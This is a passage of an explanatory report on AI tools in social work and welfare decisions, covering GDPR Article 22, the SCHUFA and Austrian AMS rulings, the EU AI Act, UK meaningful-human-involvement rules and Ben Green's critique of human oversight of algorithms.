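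Social workers know which errors matter. If they helped to plan the pilots, they could insist on counting the safeguarding concerns that the AI left out, as well as measuring time. They could also supply difficult test conversations, such as one with an interpreter or a frightened child. Research in Practice's *Developing ethical AI for social work* advises councils to demand evidence beyond suppliers' sales pitches. It also describes a centre, launched in 2025, where practitioners and people with experience of social care develop tools with computer scientists.

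Staff at Peterborough's council built their own assistant, Hey Geraldine, which answers colleagues' questions using the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. The government says the assistant has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or some 300 hours. It shows that professionals can shape a tool around their needs. But it could also spread one expert's blind spots to everybody who asks, so other experts need to check its answers.

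Helping to design a tool does not guarantee workers influence over it or protection for their clients, as the cases of Australian aged care and the Polish job centres show. Social workers would have more influence if they could stop a purchase when the tool's pilot missed an error standard they had agreed in advance.

Clients have even less say. Rothera and Macdonald invited groups of parents, carers and young people to contribute, but only one group could respond in the time available. SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) drew on discussions with suppliers, councils and others in July and August that year. It found continuing concern about whether people could give valid consent, especially if they lacked the mental capacity to understand what the tool did.

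The client is often the only other witness to the conversation, so she could be the best person to check the draft. The mother who skipped dinner would probably have noticed that "the family sometimes misses meals" was wrong. Councils could send clients the factual part of a note before the worker approves it, or read it aloud to those who find reading difficult. Councils would need to make exceptions, for instance where a violent partner might open the letter. The client could correct the record of what she said, but she should not be able to delete the social worker's concerns.

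## Laws that require a human in the decision

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human. A social worker who approves an AI draft without reading it, for example, is only nominally involved in the record.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

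If "solely" were read literally, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the decisions.

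The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman might never get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank generally would not know how the score worked. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains.

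### Applying the test to a welfare score

Suppose a city offers emergency housing grants, and its software scores applicants from 0 to 100 by their predicted chance of keeping a tenancy. A caseworker sees the score and decides. In one year 1,000 applicants score below 30, and caseworkers refuse 960 of them.

That is "almost all cases", but it doesn't prove that the caseworkers relied on the score, because they might have refused the same people anyway for having incomes that were too high. To find out, the city could ask caseworkers to record a provisional decision before they see the score. If they provisionally refused 950 of the 1,000, the score changed at most a few outcomes. If they provisionally refused only 400, the score turned 560 approvals into refusals, and it would be hard to deny that it was decisive, even though a caseworker signed every letter. The SCHUFA judgment sets no percentage,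 and a court might accept weaker evidence, such as a manager's instruction to refuse low scorers.

If the score counts as the decision, the city would probably need a law that authorises it and includes safeguards, because a grant is unlikely to depend on a contract, and consent means little from someone who would lose the chance of a home by refusing.

The city both produces the score and uses it, whereas SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations. Austria's highest administrative court (VwGH) dealt with an arrangement like the city's in *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The Austrian employment service, AMS, had software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Advisers had the final say, and a lower court had accepted that training would stop them from adopting the result unquestioningly. The VwGH held that neither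 point settled the case, because the score could still largely determine a jobseeker's group. It told the lower court to find out how advisers were meant to use the score and how much weight they gave to other factors.

In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports the court's finding that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first and had the authority, and sometimes the duty, to depart from the score. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices also monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting its results. In Poland, by contrast, the labour ministry had warned job-centre counsellors that it could inspect their changes. Advisers have much less reason to defer to the software if they expect to be questioned about agreeing too often rather than about disagreeing.

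But the court relied heavily on AMS's instructions and controls, and the software had only run as a voluntary pilot. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete the data and has abandoned the project, so nobody will find out whether Austrian advisers would have overridden the software more often than the Polish counsellors did.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 22 covers decisions, while the EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them. The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services.

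Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

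The words "authority" and "support" in Article 26 matter most for the workers in the earlier cases. A Polish counsellor with five minutes per interview had the authority to change a profile but arguably not the support to do it well. But the article sets no minimum time per case and does not forbid managers from counting overrides or questioning the people who make them.

The Act may also not cover simple tools. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined entirely by people. That would probably leave out the Polish points system and the fixed rules that Trelleborg used to decide on income support, although both had serious consequences for clients.

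These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products. A welfare office's eligibility tool could therefore come under the rules eight months before AI built into a hospital's medical device.

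### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation can now let software make many significant decisions alone, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

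The change is smaller for much of health and social care. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* explains that the general prohibition still applies to especially sensitive data, including health information. An organisation can use such data in a solely automated decision only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and either a contract or legal authority.

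Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 adds that reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic and limits. Designing the software does not count as involvement, because the designer does not influence any particular person's result.

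An Australian aged care delegate would probably fail this test, because she can confirm that the answers are accurate but cannot choose a different level. A naviHealth case manager is harder to classify, because she could approve more days and knew enough to judge when a patient needed them, but a 1% target left her little practical influence.

Employers don't always recognise when their software is making the decision. The ICO obtained information from more than 30 employers about recruitment tools. Many said the tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement.

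Under the draft, a system that only applies a rule already set by a human, such as accepting some types of payment card and declining others, also does not make a decision in this sense. A benefits office might try to describe its eligibility rules in the same way. The final guidance should rule this out, because a rule that a human wrote can still deprive someone of their rent money. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

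### The older rule against surrendering discretion

Long before public bodies used computers, English law had a rule against officials deciding only in name, and other common-law countries have similar rules. If a statute gives an official discretion, she must actually use it. She may follow a policy, but she must be willing to consider exceptions. Lawyers say that an official who treats a policy as fixed has "fettered" her discretion.

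In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry refused grants for any item costing less than £25. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. It said a ministry could have a policy precise enough to call a rule, provided it would listen to anyone with something new to say. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a court overturned a planning refusal because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

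A public body could break the rule in both ways with one piece of software. If a city refuses every housing applicant the software scores below 30 and won't hear arguments for an exception, it has fettered its discretion. If caseworkers treat the score as final, they have let whoever designed the software decide. A caseworker who considers an exception is therefore doing what the law requires, even if her manager sees it as a departure from policy.

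The rule has no effect where a statute or valid regulation leaves the official no discretion. Australia's Aged Care Rules set the level that follows from a person's answers, so a delegate who accepts it isn't surrendering a power she was supposed to use. Parliament could give her that power, as Ruston's bill would for assessors. Otherwise, the client has to challenge the statute or regulation itself, for instance by arguing that the government used the wrong kind of law, as in Poland's constitutional case.

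In 2020, four working single mothers in Britain won a challenge of this kind against the rules for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. When an employer paid wages a few days early because of a weekend, the automated calculation could count two monthly salaries in one assessment period and none in the next. The mothers' benefit rose and fell as a result, and they lost money overall. The Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by not making an exception, and the government then changed the regulations. Because the mothers had challenged the rule, the ruling also helped other claimants with the same problem.

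### Protection for the worker and rights for the client

None of these laws directly forbids an employer to punish a worker for overriding a system. The ICO came close in a 2019 official statement, where it said that reviewers must be "confident that they will not be penalised" for an override (quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). Although the statement does not give a worker a way to get her job back, it gives her a good argument, because an employer that disciplines people for disagreeing will find it harder to claim that they are meaningfully involved.

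EU whistleblower law protects workers who report breaches of data protection law, and the AI Act extends that protection to breaches of its own rules. A caseworker who reports her office for punishing overrides may therefore have more protection than a colleague who only overrides the system.

| | Help for a worker who overrides | The client's own right |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Indirect: punishing overrides weakens the employer's claim that a human decides | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision counts as solely automated |
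| EU AI Act | The employer must give overseers authority and support | An explanation of the AI's role in certain significant decisions, even if a human made them |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Indirect, as under the GDPR | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a chance to contest, if no human was meaningfully involved |
| Rule against surrendering discretion | A legal reason to consider exceptions | A court can cancel the decision, but usually orders a new one instead of granting the benefit |

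Under both versions of Article 22, clients lose these rights when a worker is properly involved in the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which a person can request after a solely automated decision. If software alone refuses a mother's grant, she can ask for a human to review the refusal. If a competent caseworker considered the score and refused the grant, these provisions don't entitle her to another review, even if the caseworker's judgement was poor. She then depends on the ordinary appeal system, which is strong for some benefits and nearly absent for others.

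Clients may also struggle to prove that a right applies to them. In June 2026, in a case about credit scores, the VwGH (2026) ruled that a person's right to an explanation of automated decision-making applies only if there was a specific automated decision about them. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, but the lower court had not established whether the company then made a decision based on it. The possibility that the score had influenced a decision was not enough. An applicant who doesn't know that an office used a score is unlikely to have the evidence for such a claim.

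### Ben Green's critique

Even workers with full legal authority may be unable to do what these laws expect. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance and other documents that called for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result.

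Green first argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Training does not eliminate automation bias, and explaining an algorithm's recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did depart from algorithms' recommendations, but often to jail people the algorithms recommended releasing. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then expect the same staff to spot its mistakes.

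The second argument is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentences.

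Human oversight also gives leaders someone else to blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool before they use it, in two stages:

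1. The agency publishes a report showing that the tool is acceptable in principle, reliable enough for the stakes and suited to the decision. If staff will oversee it, the agency must show by experiment that they can, testing the arrangement first with laypeople and then with practitioners.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the tool without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council agrees.

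Green would give algorithms a smaller role in decisions that depend more on individual judgement, and no role where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. An agency that adopts an algorithm would also have to keep monitoring how its staff use it.

### Replies to Green

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Green acknowledges that child protection workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and the later trial in Larimer County gives some further evidence that people and a tool can work well together. In both places, workers had information that the score left out and enough authority to act on it. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied also had such authority, but most used it badly, so authority alone is not enough.

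Better design may also improve oversight. Green says that how much it could improve is an open question, and cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. In Douglas County, though, teams that did this hardly ever changed their minds after seeing the advice.

Human involvement can also matter when it does not reduce the error rate. A person who loses a benefit may want to explain her circumstances, including ones the system's designers did not anticipate, to someone who can respond. Green would agree that many decisions need this kind of judgement, but objects to agencies using it as an excuse for tools they should have fixed or rejected.

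Approval in advance can fail too. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that left out the legal warning, and an agency could write an equally misleading report about an algorithm. Publishing the report would help, but conditions change after approval. NaviHealth tightened its target from 3% to 1% in a year, and testing case managers under the first target would have shown little about how they would behave under the second.

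Regulators also need a better measure than how often staff disagree with a tool. Some guidance that Green reviewed warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But if a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, perfect reviewers would agree with it 98% of the time, and careless reviewers who approve everything would agree 100%. In a small office, that difference could easily be due to chance.

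An agency could instead give staff invented files in which some of the tool's results are deliberately wrong, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct results they change. The software fault in Allegheny created a similar test by accident, but invented files would put no child at risk. To find out whether pressure from managers affects oversight, the agency could repeat the test after it introduces a new target or raises caseloads. The files would have to look like ordinary work, since people who know they are taking a test will probably check more carefully.
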